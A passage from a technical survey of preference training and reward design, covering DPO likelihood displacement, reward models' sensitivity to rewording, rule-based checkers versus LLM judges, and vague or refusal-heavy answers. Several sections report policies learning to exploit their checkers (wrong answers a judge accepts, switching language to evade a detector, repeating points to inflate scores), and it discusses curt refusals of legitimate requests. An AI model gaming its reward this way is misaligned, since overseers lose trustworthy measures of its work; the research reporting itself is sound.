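The cause is how a model computes its logits. It represents the context as a vector h and each token as a vector w, and a token's logit is the product w·h. The gap between the logits of the preferred output (w⁺) and the rejected one (w⁻) is (w⁺ − w⁻)·h, and DPO widens it by moving h in the direction of w⁺ − w⁻. If the two token vectors are similar, their shared part cancels out of this difference. In a simple example, the first number in each vector stands for denial and the second for emphasis.

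| | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Change in logit per step | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Probability before training | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Probability after four steps | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−0.5, −0.5), which points away from both denial and emphasis. "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the training succeeded by DPO's measure, but the model now usually answers "Yes". If the pair had been "No" over "Yes", the difference would have been (2, 0), and the logits for both "No" and "Never" would have risen. The example ignores the token vectors, which training also changes.

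In a sense, the preference in this example was about tone, since "Never" is just a more emphatic "No". The preference pair contained enough information for DPO to make the model less emphatic, but the easiest way to do that also made the model less likely to give a negative answer.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score:

CHES = a·b − a·a

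Here a is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the preferred output, and b is the same sum for the rejected one. The score is high if b points in the same direction as a and is at least as long. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred outputs lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Edit distance, which counts changes in wording, did not predict the losses. The losses depended on how similar the model's representations of the two outputs were, and two texts can have similar representations without sharing many words.

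### When training to refuse reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal or an answer. Refusals were preferred to answers, and a reward model ranked the two responses when both were refusals or both were answers. Because both models were already fairly cautious, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

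DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on requests outside the training set, even though no pair marked a harmful answer as preferred over a refusal. As with "No" and "Never", training that made the rejected refusal less likely also made the preferred one less likely. Training separately on pairs of two harmful answers had the same effect.

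The best remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised the refusal rate. Results were similar with up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again with more than that. Training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models also avoided the problem. Adding the exact-token loss on the preferred output prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

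Each remedy has a drawback when it matters how a model refuses. "No" and "I'm sorry, I can't help with that, but here is a number you can call" are both refusals, but a person in distress may care very much which one they get. The obvious way to teach this difference is to train on pairs of refusals, but such pairs tend to have high CHES scores, so the filter removes most of them. The added exact-token loss keeps these pairs but again pushes the model to reproduce one particular wording.

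These experiments don't show that DPO usually does harm. Razin and colleagues point out that it has improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. The refusal experiment had many similar pairs because the same model wrote both responses and already mostly behaved as intended. Developers who repeat preference training on a model's own outputs will probably create such pairs more often as the model improves.

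### Later explanations and remedies

Researchers still disagree about the main cause of displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that an update on one pair also raises the probability of responses with similar meanings. In a large dataset, updates from different pairs can therefore interfere with one another, which the paper suggests may cause displacement. DPO rewards paraphrases of a preferred output only through this spillover, so removing it entirely would be undesirable.

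*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) instead attributes the problem to how DPO defines its implicit reward, as the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's. According to this explanation, the reward isn't normalised, so it doesn't fully account for responses outside the pair. The two explanations are compatible, since the similarity of a pair could determine where the probability goes once the loss allows it to move outside the pair.

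Other work changes the loss. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response dominates training, and they limit its influence. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence from which DPO is derived. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue, so these changes don't seem to have solved it.

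GRPO has a related weakness, because it also lowers the probability of some outputs. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), correct answers often gained very little probability during training or lost some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports the same for models that use search tools, and shows that the effect is stronger when the model represents wrong and right answers similarly. A strict final check would make this worse, because the correct paraphrases it rejects closely resemble the answers it accepts.

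A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, with the implicit reward as its score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared such models with ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the hidden vectors. Both kinds can be trained with the same data, loss and starting model, but the implicit ones relied more on individual tokens and did worse when the wording changed. Swamy and colleagues tried to explain why two-stage preference training has an advantage, and this may be another reason.

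### Reward models and reworded answers

Ordinary reward models are sensitive to wording too. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading ones. (This Wu is not the one who rewrote the exact-token loss as reinforcement learning.) They started from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher, and changed the prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the models before and after five of the changes.

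| Change | Skywork, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-70B | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Repeated translation into Spanish and back | 90 → 75 | 88 → 74 | 92 → 79 |
| Random letter added to 30% of words | 91 → 88 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 89 |
| One word deleted | 91 → 89 | 88 → 86 | 92 → 90 |
| Formats of right and wrong answers swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |

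Two of the three models lost far more accuracy from a fluent paraphrase than from typing errors. The mathematics result shows one way this can happen. In RewardBench, right answers to the mathematics questions always box the final result and wrong ones put it under a heading, so a model that has learned to prefer boxes scores well until someone swaps the formats.

Some of the drop after paraphrasing may come from the paraphrases rather than the reward models. The paraphrases received only a small manual check for equivalence, not a strict one. The same language model also rewrote both answers, which probably made them sound more alike. If raters preferred an answer partly for its style, rewriting may have removed that reason.

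Later results are mixed. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models kept their preferences after another model reworded every answer. The better answers met a particular user's requirements and the worse ones did not, so the differences may have been easier to recognise in any wording. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that the style of the model that wrote an answer explains only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for individual models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language models that score a recorded sequence of actions against an instruction. Rewording the instruction alone changed their scores, and changing its sentence structure usually had a larger effect than changing its words. Higher average accuracy did not always come with greater stability.

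### Training for equal scores

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For each rated answer y with rating s, Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase ỹ, and training minimised

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α = 10. Suppose an answer has a rating of 4. A reward model that gives it 4 and its paraphrase 3 has a loss of 10, while one that gives both 3.5 has a loss of only 0.25. The objective thus accepts a less accurate rating in return for consistency. A simpler alternative gives the paraphrase the same rating and trains on it as an additional example, in which case the two losses would be 1 and 0.5.

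The next table compares this model with one trained the standard way on the same ratings. "Rewritten" is the accuracy over all the changes that apply to each category, and the last two columns show how many points each model lost to paraphrasing alone.

| | Original, standard | Original, equal scores | Rewritten, standard | Rewritten, equal scores | Paraphrase loss, standard | Paraphrase loss, equal scores |
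|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

Training on paraphrases also made the model more robust to the other changes, even ones as different as a misleading instruction in the prompt, a result Wu and colleagues call remarkable. The simpler alternative also helped, but less.

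The results on paraphrases themselves are less consistent. On difficult chat, where the two answers differ subtly, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing hardly changed, and accuracy on the original answers fell by 4.2 points. The new model therefore got about 60% of the paraphrased pairs right, compared with about 64% for the standard model. Reward models that learn to ignore small differences will sometimes miss important ones.

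To test whether the more robust reward model led to better outputs, Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt and selected the one each reward model scored highest. They also fine-tuned the language model on the selected answers. Llama-3-70B rated the results from the more robust reward model better in up to 59% of cases. When the two answers were nearly equal in length, the win rates were 58% and 57% for selecting among 64 answers and 52% for fine-tuning. Each comparison used only 100 to 250 prompts, so 52% is close to a tie. Llama-3-70B had also written the paraphrases, which could have favoured a reward model trained on them, and no people rated the outputs.

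The effect of this training on tone depends on the paraphraser. Wu and colleagues instructed it to keep the style and exact meaning, so they were not trying to make the reward model ignore politeness or caution. But if the paraphraser sometimes turns "this may be an infection" into "this is an infection", the objective trains the reward model to score the two alike, and a policy trained on that reward would have less incentive to express doubt. The same would apply to politeness if the paraphraser turned "Could you send me the file?" into "Send me the file", though a person who wants help with an email to a new employer will probably want the polite version.

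Current reward models already have difficulty with requests for a particular style. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs answers in different styles with prompts that call for each style. For the term "armed robbery", a formal, terse answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, longer one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Four reward models, three of them from the Skywork family, averaged only 65 to 70. Training them to score both answers equally would make this worse, because the better answer depends on the prompt.

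## Final answers: exact match against judged equivalence

Many mathematics and science problems have a known answer, so reinforcement learning on them doesn't need a reward model trained on preferences. A checker compares the policy's final answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 or 0. As with the exact-prefix reward of Reinforcement Pre-Training, the reasoning before the answer can take any form. The pressure towards one wording therefore applies only to the last few characters, but those characters decide the whole reward. If the reference is "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5" or "one half", the checker has to accept either as the same answer.

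A checker can fail to reward a correct answer (a false rejection) or reward a wrong one (a false acceptance). In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that checkers that match answers by fixed rules mostly make false rejections, while judges mostly make false acceptances, with exceptions on both sides.

### Rules and judges

A rule-based checker first normalises the two answers and then compares them. The one in *Omni-R1* (2026) works in this order:

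1. It finds the final answer by looking for a fixed marker in the output.
2. It removes differences in spacing and punctuation, and phrases such as "Answer is".
3. If both answers can be read as numbers, it compares their values.
4. If they contain mathematical expressions, it tests whether the expressions are equivalent.
5. Otherwise it compares the texts, and accepts only a close match.

This kind of checker can treat "0.5" and "1/2" as the same number, but "one half" fails the text comparison unless someone has written a rule for it.

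A judge receives the reference and the final answer, usually with the question. The instructions in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) tell the judge to accept decimals for fractions, unsimplified forms and rearranged algebra, but to be strict about numerical values and signs. A judge can also use the context to recognize that "45°" and "π/4" are the same answer when a question asks for an angle, although a rule-based checker may reject one. But a judge takes more computation than a rule-based checker, its mistakes are harder to predict, and it may accept an answer that is true but gives too little information. *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that equivalence can depend on unstated assumptions. Its own method was the most accurate in its comparison, averaging 93.05% on four test sets, which still means an error in about one of every 14 cases.

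Small details of a checker's rules can determine whether it accepts a correct answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote nearly 5,000 known answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and gave them to four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of them. In that library's default configuration, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Adding a full stop could be enough to get a correct answer marked wrong. Models don't produce such rewrites in the same proportions, so these figures don't estimate error rates in training.

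One of the four also accepted some wrong answers. It treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more.

### The cost of strictness

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer problems from a large mathematics collection. A common rule-based checker marked about 226,000 of its answers wrong. Two language models re-examined those answers and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the answers both models had accepted and found that 199 were correct. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and notation.

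The 38% is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the model's answers, as the paper's abstract presents it. The share of correct answers that the checker rejected could be much lower. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 problems right and the checker rejects 15% of the correct answers. It then rejects 120 correct answers along with the 200 wrong ones, so 37.5% of the rejected answers are correct.

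In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often three rule-based checkers reject correct answers. They collected answers to problems from four mathematics datasets and compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators. When the checkers accepted an answer from the strongest model, it was correct about 99% of the time or more. The simplest checker rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. On a set of general science questions, the three rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems with more complicated answers.

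In GRPO, a false rejection can remove the learning signal for a whole prompt. If only one of eight rollouts is correct and the checker rejects it, all eight score 0 and there is no advantage to learn from. If a judge accepts it, its advantage is +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Xu and colleagues found that about 20% of rollouts were false rejections when they trained on difficult questions. Early in training, the rule-based checker marked no rollout correct for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% for the language models.

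They therefore fine-tuned TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to re-examine answers that the rules reject. TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. Using it added 6% to the cost of training. The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of two models after training with each reward.

| | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
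| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a test that Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to check. TinyV raised the average score on the other three tests by only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Xu and colleagues also picked training questions known to produce false rejections, so the benefit on an ordinary dataset would probably be smaller. However, they graded the other three tests with the rule-based checker, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

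A policy can also learn to avoid false rejections by changing how it writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task, though later than with a correct checker. Strictness therefore pushes a policy towards a particular form, but the policy usually still has to get the answer right. If the checker rejects every answer in some subject, however, the policy has nothing to learn from in that subject.

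### Counting the errors of two checkers

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers and 300 are correct. A strict checker rejects 20% of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. A judge rejects 2% of the correct answers but accepts 5% of the 700 wrong ones. The strict checker makes 60 errors and the judge makes 6 + 35 = 41. The judge is therefore more accurate, at 95.9% against 94.0%.

The judge also looks better by a measure from *Rate or Fate?* (2026):

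J = 1 − false-acceptance rate − false-rejection rate

J is 0.80 for the strict checker and 0.93 for the judge. The theory predicts that if the errors are random, a policy keeps learning as long as J is above zero, and a lower J mainly slows learning. Experiments on programming tasks in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) support this for moderate error rates. The best test reward was 0.892 with 5% random errors of each kind, 0.900 when false rejections rose to 30%, and 0.905 when false acceptances rose to 30% instead. These are mostly single runs, so the small differences mean little.

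But a judge's errors are often not random. Suppose the 35 wrong answers share a feature, and the judge accepts every answer that has it. On a problem the policy can't solve, an answer with this feature may be the only one of eight to earn a reward. Its advantage is then +2.65, the same as a rescued correct answer would get. Training makes such answers more common, and they replace real attempts to solve the problem. Suppose the policy eventually gives 800 such answers, 100 correct answers and 100 other wrong ones.

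| Answers | Checker | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Errors | Average reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy changes | Strict | 60 | 0 | 60 | 24.0% | 30% |
| Before the policy changes | Judge | 6 | 35 | 41 | 32.9% | 30% |
| After the policy changes | Judge | 2 | 800 | 802 | 89.8% | 10% |
| After the policy changes | Strict | 20 | 0 | 20 | 8.0% | 10% |

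The judge has not changed, but its false-acceptance rate has risen from 5% to 89% because the policy now produces mostly answers that the judge gets wrong. Its J is now only 0.09. The strict checker would also have prevented this change in the policy, since answers with the feature would have received no reward. So a judge that is more accurate than the strict checker on a fixed set of answers can be much worse as a reward.

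### When the reward rises without accuracy

Huang and colleagues observed this kind of reversal in training. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to judge answers. On a fixed test, fine-tuning improved the model's judgments of answers that the rules had rejected, raising its recall (the share of correct answers it accepted) from 49% to 62% and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 68% to 73%. They then used the model in GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, where the rules checked every answer first and the model judged only those they rejected.

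After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply. The reward GPT-4o would have given the same policy did not rise, and later fell steeply, as did accuracy on the test problems. The policy had learned to produce kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepted. The table compares this judge with the rules alone and with general-verifier, an existing judge of the same size. The first two rows are averages over six mathematics tests, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

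| Training problems | Rules alone | Rules and general-verifier | Rules and fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

These are the best results from each run, so they don't include the later collapse. On the science questions, even the best version trained with the fine-tuned judge scored slightly below the untrained model's 36.4.

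Huang and colleagues conclude that judges become more vulnerable after fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed, since general-verifier had also been trained to check answers and improved results on all three datasets. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, without fine-tuning, also did well, raising the DeepScaleR average to 57.3. But separate tests showed that this model was easy to mislead, and Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover how to mislead it. Gupta and Joshi report that judges, including some large general-purpose models, have accepted answers with no content.

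Controlled experiments by Egashira and colleagues help explain why some false acceptances do more harm than others. One of their checkers accepted answers within a set distance of the correct value. With a tolerance of 10%, 72 would pass for 79.637. The policy learned to get close enough, nearly every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stopped. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct value, it made fewer errors at the start, but the final results were worse. Another checker accepted any output that contained a certain word. If outputs with that word tended to contain poor reasoning, training could destroy the skill. In one such run, final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

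False acceptances can also be fairly harmless if the policy has no way to produce more of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. These errors are persistent, so they don't average out as random ones do. Gupta and Joshi found that they raised the training reward by about 8 points but did not reduce accuracy on new problems or become more common over 800 steps. Most of this research also uses a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

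### Rules first, judge second

Using a judge only for answers that the rules reject saves computation and recovers many correct answers. In the worked example, the judge would check 760 answers instead of 1,000. If it were as accurate on these as on the rest, it would reject only about one of the 60 correct answers among them. But it would still check all 700 wrong answers and accept 35 of them, so this arrangement does little to prevent false acceptances, as the runs with the fine-tuned judge show.

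*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark for Olympiad-level problem solving, uses only the rules for the training reward and only the judge to evaluate the finished model. In a test on 6,720 answers to parts of problems, the rules accepted 739, and the judge accepted 1,753 of the rest. If all these verdicts are right, the rules accept only 30% of the correct answers. The policy can't exploit the judge during training, but it gets no reward for most of its correct answers.

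Whether a judge is worth the risk depends on the type of answer. According to *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a strong judge becomes highly important in training when the answers are harder to verify. For problems with plain numerical answers, a judge may improve too little on a good set of rules to justify the risk.

### Better judges and human audits

Developers can also train the judge on wrong answers. TinyV's training set had 159,000 examples, half correct and half wrong, so the model could not do well by accepting everything. But Xu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers it accepts. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned a judge on inputs that had previously misled it. False acceptances during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and no runs collapsed, compared with eight with the original judge. A new search still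 found inputs that misled the improved judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

The form of the judge's output may also matter. The judges that Huang and colleagues found easiest to mislead write out their reasoning before they decide. The researchers also trained a policy with xVerify, a 3-billion-parameter judge that gives its verdict directly. xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for the best version trained with rules alone. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from one run with one small policy.

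Occasionally using a more reliable checker can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker on every tenth step, policies that would have stopped improving mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept the behavior that earned false acceptances and learned to combine it with correct answers.

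For many tasks, the only more reliable checker is a person. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, so developers need separate evidence about correctness. In their experiments, even partial audits let them reduce accepted errors while increasing correct answers.

An audit should sample accepted and rejected answers separately. In the worked example, an auditor examining 50 of the judge's accepted answers would expect to find about 5 wrong ones at the start and about 45 after the policy had changed. A sample of rejected answers would show nothing unusual. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports such an audit. One of the authors examined 177 of a checker's verdicts and confirmed 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections.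 In one of the two mistaken rejections, the problem itself was faulty. The checker required a counterexample, but none existed, as the model had correctly said.

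## Vague and evasive answers

A judge can correctly mark an answer as true and still reward an unhelpful answer, because a true answer may leave out what the user asked for. This is a particular risk for paraphrase-tolerant objectives. The exact-token loss penalises any departure from the reference, vague or not, but designers of a meaning-based score must decide how much of the reference's meaning an answer has to keep. Giving credit for "dessert" where the reference has "cake" is the same mistake with a single word.

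### One-way and two-way entailment

Suppose a user asks when a bridge closed, and the reference answer is "The bridge closed at nine on Tuesday evening." A judge could test a model's answer in several ways.

| Answer | Doesn't contradict the reference | Follows from the reference | Entails the reference | Entailment both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It shut at 9 p.m. on Tuesday | yes | yes | yes | yes |
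| It closed in the evening | yes | yes | no | no |
| It closed at nine on Tuesday evening because of high winds | yes | no | yes | no |
| I'm not sure when it closed | yes | no | no | no |
| It closed at eight on Tuesday evening | no | no | no | no |

If the reference answer gives a specific time in the evening, a judge that only checks for contradictions will accept an answer that gives no time, such as "I'm not sure." Requiring the answer to follow from the reference excludes "I'm not sure" but still accepts "in the evening."

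If a reward gives 1 to every answer that follows from the reference, a policy earns more by being vague whenever it is uncertain. Suppose it accurately assigns a probability of 0.60 to an event happening at nine on Tuesday evening and 0.95 to it happening in the evening. The precise answer then earns 0.60 on average, "in the evening" earns 0.95, and "at some point" always earns 1. If the reference must also follow from the answer, the precise answer still earns 0.60 on average, but the vague ones earn nothing.

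Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use two-way entailment to measure how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that entail each other, given the question. Semantic entropy is then

−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of group C. It is zero if every answer means the same, however the wording varies. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a right answer got a better confidence score than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that treats each wording as a separate answer.

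The test can also be too strict. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice in three samples. The method put the year and the full date in different groups and wrongly flagged a likely error, although the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues say the exact day probably didn't matter in this context. Used as a reward, the same test would reject the full date if the reference gave only the year, just as it rejects the answer about high winds above. Automatic versions of the test also make mistakes. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), two of them agreed with a human rater on roughly 80% to 89% of answer pairs.

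Some rewards check entailment in one direction only. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model checks whether the available evidence entails each sentence of the policy's reasoning. The reward adds the average result to a score for the final answer. A few safe sentences can raise that average as much as a full argument. The score for the final answer reduces this problem, but a request for an explanation has no final answer to check.

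### A reference with five facts

Requiring entailment in both directions is too strict for long answers, which often agree with the reference only in part. A scorer can instead split both texts into claims and measure precision, the share of the answer's claims that follow from the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's claims that the answer states. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

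Suppose the reference about the bridge contains five facts: the day, the time, the cause, the diversion and when the bridge will reopen. The table shows the scores of three answers and the advantages GRPO would give them if they formed one group.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Advantage, precision | Advantage, recall | Advantage, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct fact, nothing else | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | +1.00 | −1.37 | −0.86 |
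| All five facts among twenty claims | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.40 | −1.37 | +0.98 | −0.54 |
| Four correct facts and one wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | +0.37 | +0.39 | +1.40 |

An answer can score high on precision by saying almost nothing and high on recall by saying everything. A strict two-way test would give all three answers 0, so they would provide no training signal for GRPO. F1 is highest for the answer most people would probably choose, but it counts all facts equally. If the one wrong fact is the reopening time, a driver who relies on it may be worse off than with the one-fact answer.

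Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), a different Chen from the one behind ParaPO, saw both problems in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They scored answers with VeriScore, the reference-free claim checker from the BLEU experiments. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the policy learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An early model also learned to give detailed but unhelpful answers. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

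Their final reward has a term for each problem:

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. Because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less than the one before. Before weighting, the second adds 0.41 to the logarithmic term and the fifty-first adds 0.02. Across six sets of prompts, the trained model's share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while its answers contained 23% more supported claims. For DPO, Chen and colleagues used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, because the more accurate answer is often the shorter one and DPO would otherwise have trained the model to be brief.

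### A judge that learned to flood and repeat

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered the weakness of recall in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where they trained judges to critique two responses and then choose the better one. Rewarding only the choice is noisy because a guess is right half the time. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly. They therefore also rewarded judges for making the same points as a human critic. A language model extracts the points from both critiques and matches them by meaning, so the judge doesn't need to use the human's wording.

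Before training, the researchers tested several ways to score the match on 49 hand-labelled critiques. Recall with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer did best, telling sound critiques from unsound ones 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for F1 over the same points. But when they trained with recall as the reward, the judge learned to write too many critiques, and the reward rose while benchmark results fell. As with the judges that accept wrong mathematical answers, good agreement with people on a fixed sample did not make the score safe to optimise.

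Wang and colleagues switched to F1 on the core points, and gave the extra reward only if the judge had chosen the right response and F1 was above 0.5. This worked for longer. Late in training, however, the judge learned to repeat identical points, so its critiques became very long, the extra reward rose and its choices got worse.

A judge can raise its score by repeating matching points if the scorer counts every repeat. Suppose a human critique makes five points, and the judge's critique matches two of them and adds two others. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.44, which is too low to earn the extra reward. If the judge states each matching point five times, precision rises to 10/12 and F1 to 0.54, which is high enough to earn it. The researchers responded by instructing the scorer to check for repetition first.

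With the critique reward, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% over seven test sets, against 61.6% without it. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match its seven scores.) The critiques also became more specific, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 after training on choices alone. Training on choices alone had favoured general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". A reward for meaning can therefore make a model less vague if it measures coverage and the scorer doesn't reward padding.

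### Dull replies from exact-token training

Models trained on exact wording can be vague too. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reports on small dialogue models trained with the exact-token loss on film subtitles and Twitter conversations. On the film data, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of all replies. One model ranked "I don't know" well above "Twenty-five" as a reply to "How old are you?".

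*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies resemble one another more than specific replies do. Suppose 10% of people asked their age answer "I don't know" and the other 90% are split evenly among 60 ages. Each age then has a probability of 1.5%, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply, even though most people give their age. This is another form of the competition between strings that Holtzman and colleagues described, except that here the replies differ in meaning.

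The loss is only partly to blame. In this example the model has learned the right proportions, and random sampling would produce an age nine times in ten. The dull reply wins because the system searches for the most probable string. Indeed, Li and colleagues left the training loss alone and changed how the system chose its output, using the score

log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

which penalises replies that would be probable after any message. On Twitter, an equivalent version raised the number of distinct word pairs, relative to the length of the output, from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges, under instructions to favour specific replies, preferred it by a small but significant margin. The benefit may not have been general, since *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) later observed that the method often failed to make replies more informative.

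None of these experiments isolates the effect of paraphrase tolerance on vagueness. Wang and colleagues compared a reward for meaning with a reward for the right choice, not with one for matching words. Chen and colleagues had no reference texts. In the closest comparison, described earlier, training on BLEU led to slightly higher VeriScore results than training with a reward model, but that reward model didn't compare answers with a reference. A proper test would train the same policy on the same references with BLEU, one-way entailment and two-way entailment, and then have people count how many of the requested facts each answer contains.

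### From refusals to safe completions

A refusal avoids the question, and a judge that checks only whether the model refused scores a curt refusal the same as a considerate one. OpenAI's models up to o3 learned either to comply or to refuse depending on the apparent intent of the request, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one phrased in neutral engineering language and refused the more suspicious-sounding one in a single sentence.

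Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the output instead of the request. SFT first teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where s measures compliance with the safety policy and h measures helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering something safe that serves the user's goals. The next table uses invented scores for a risky request.

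| Response | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
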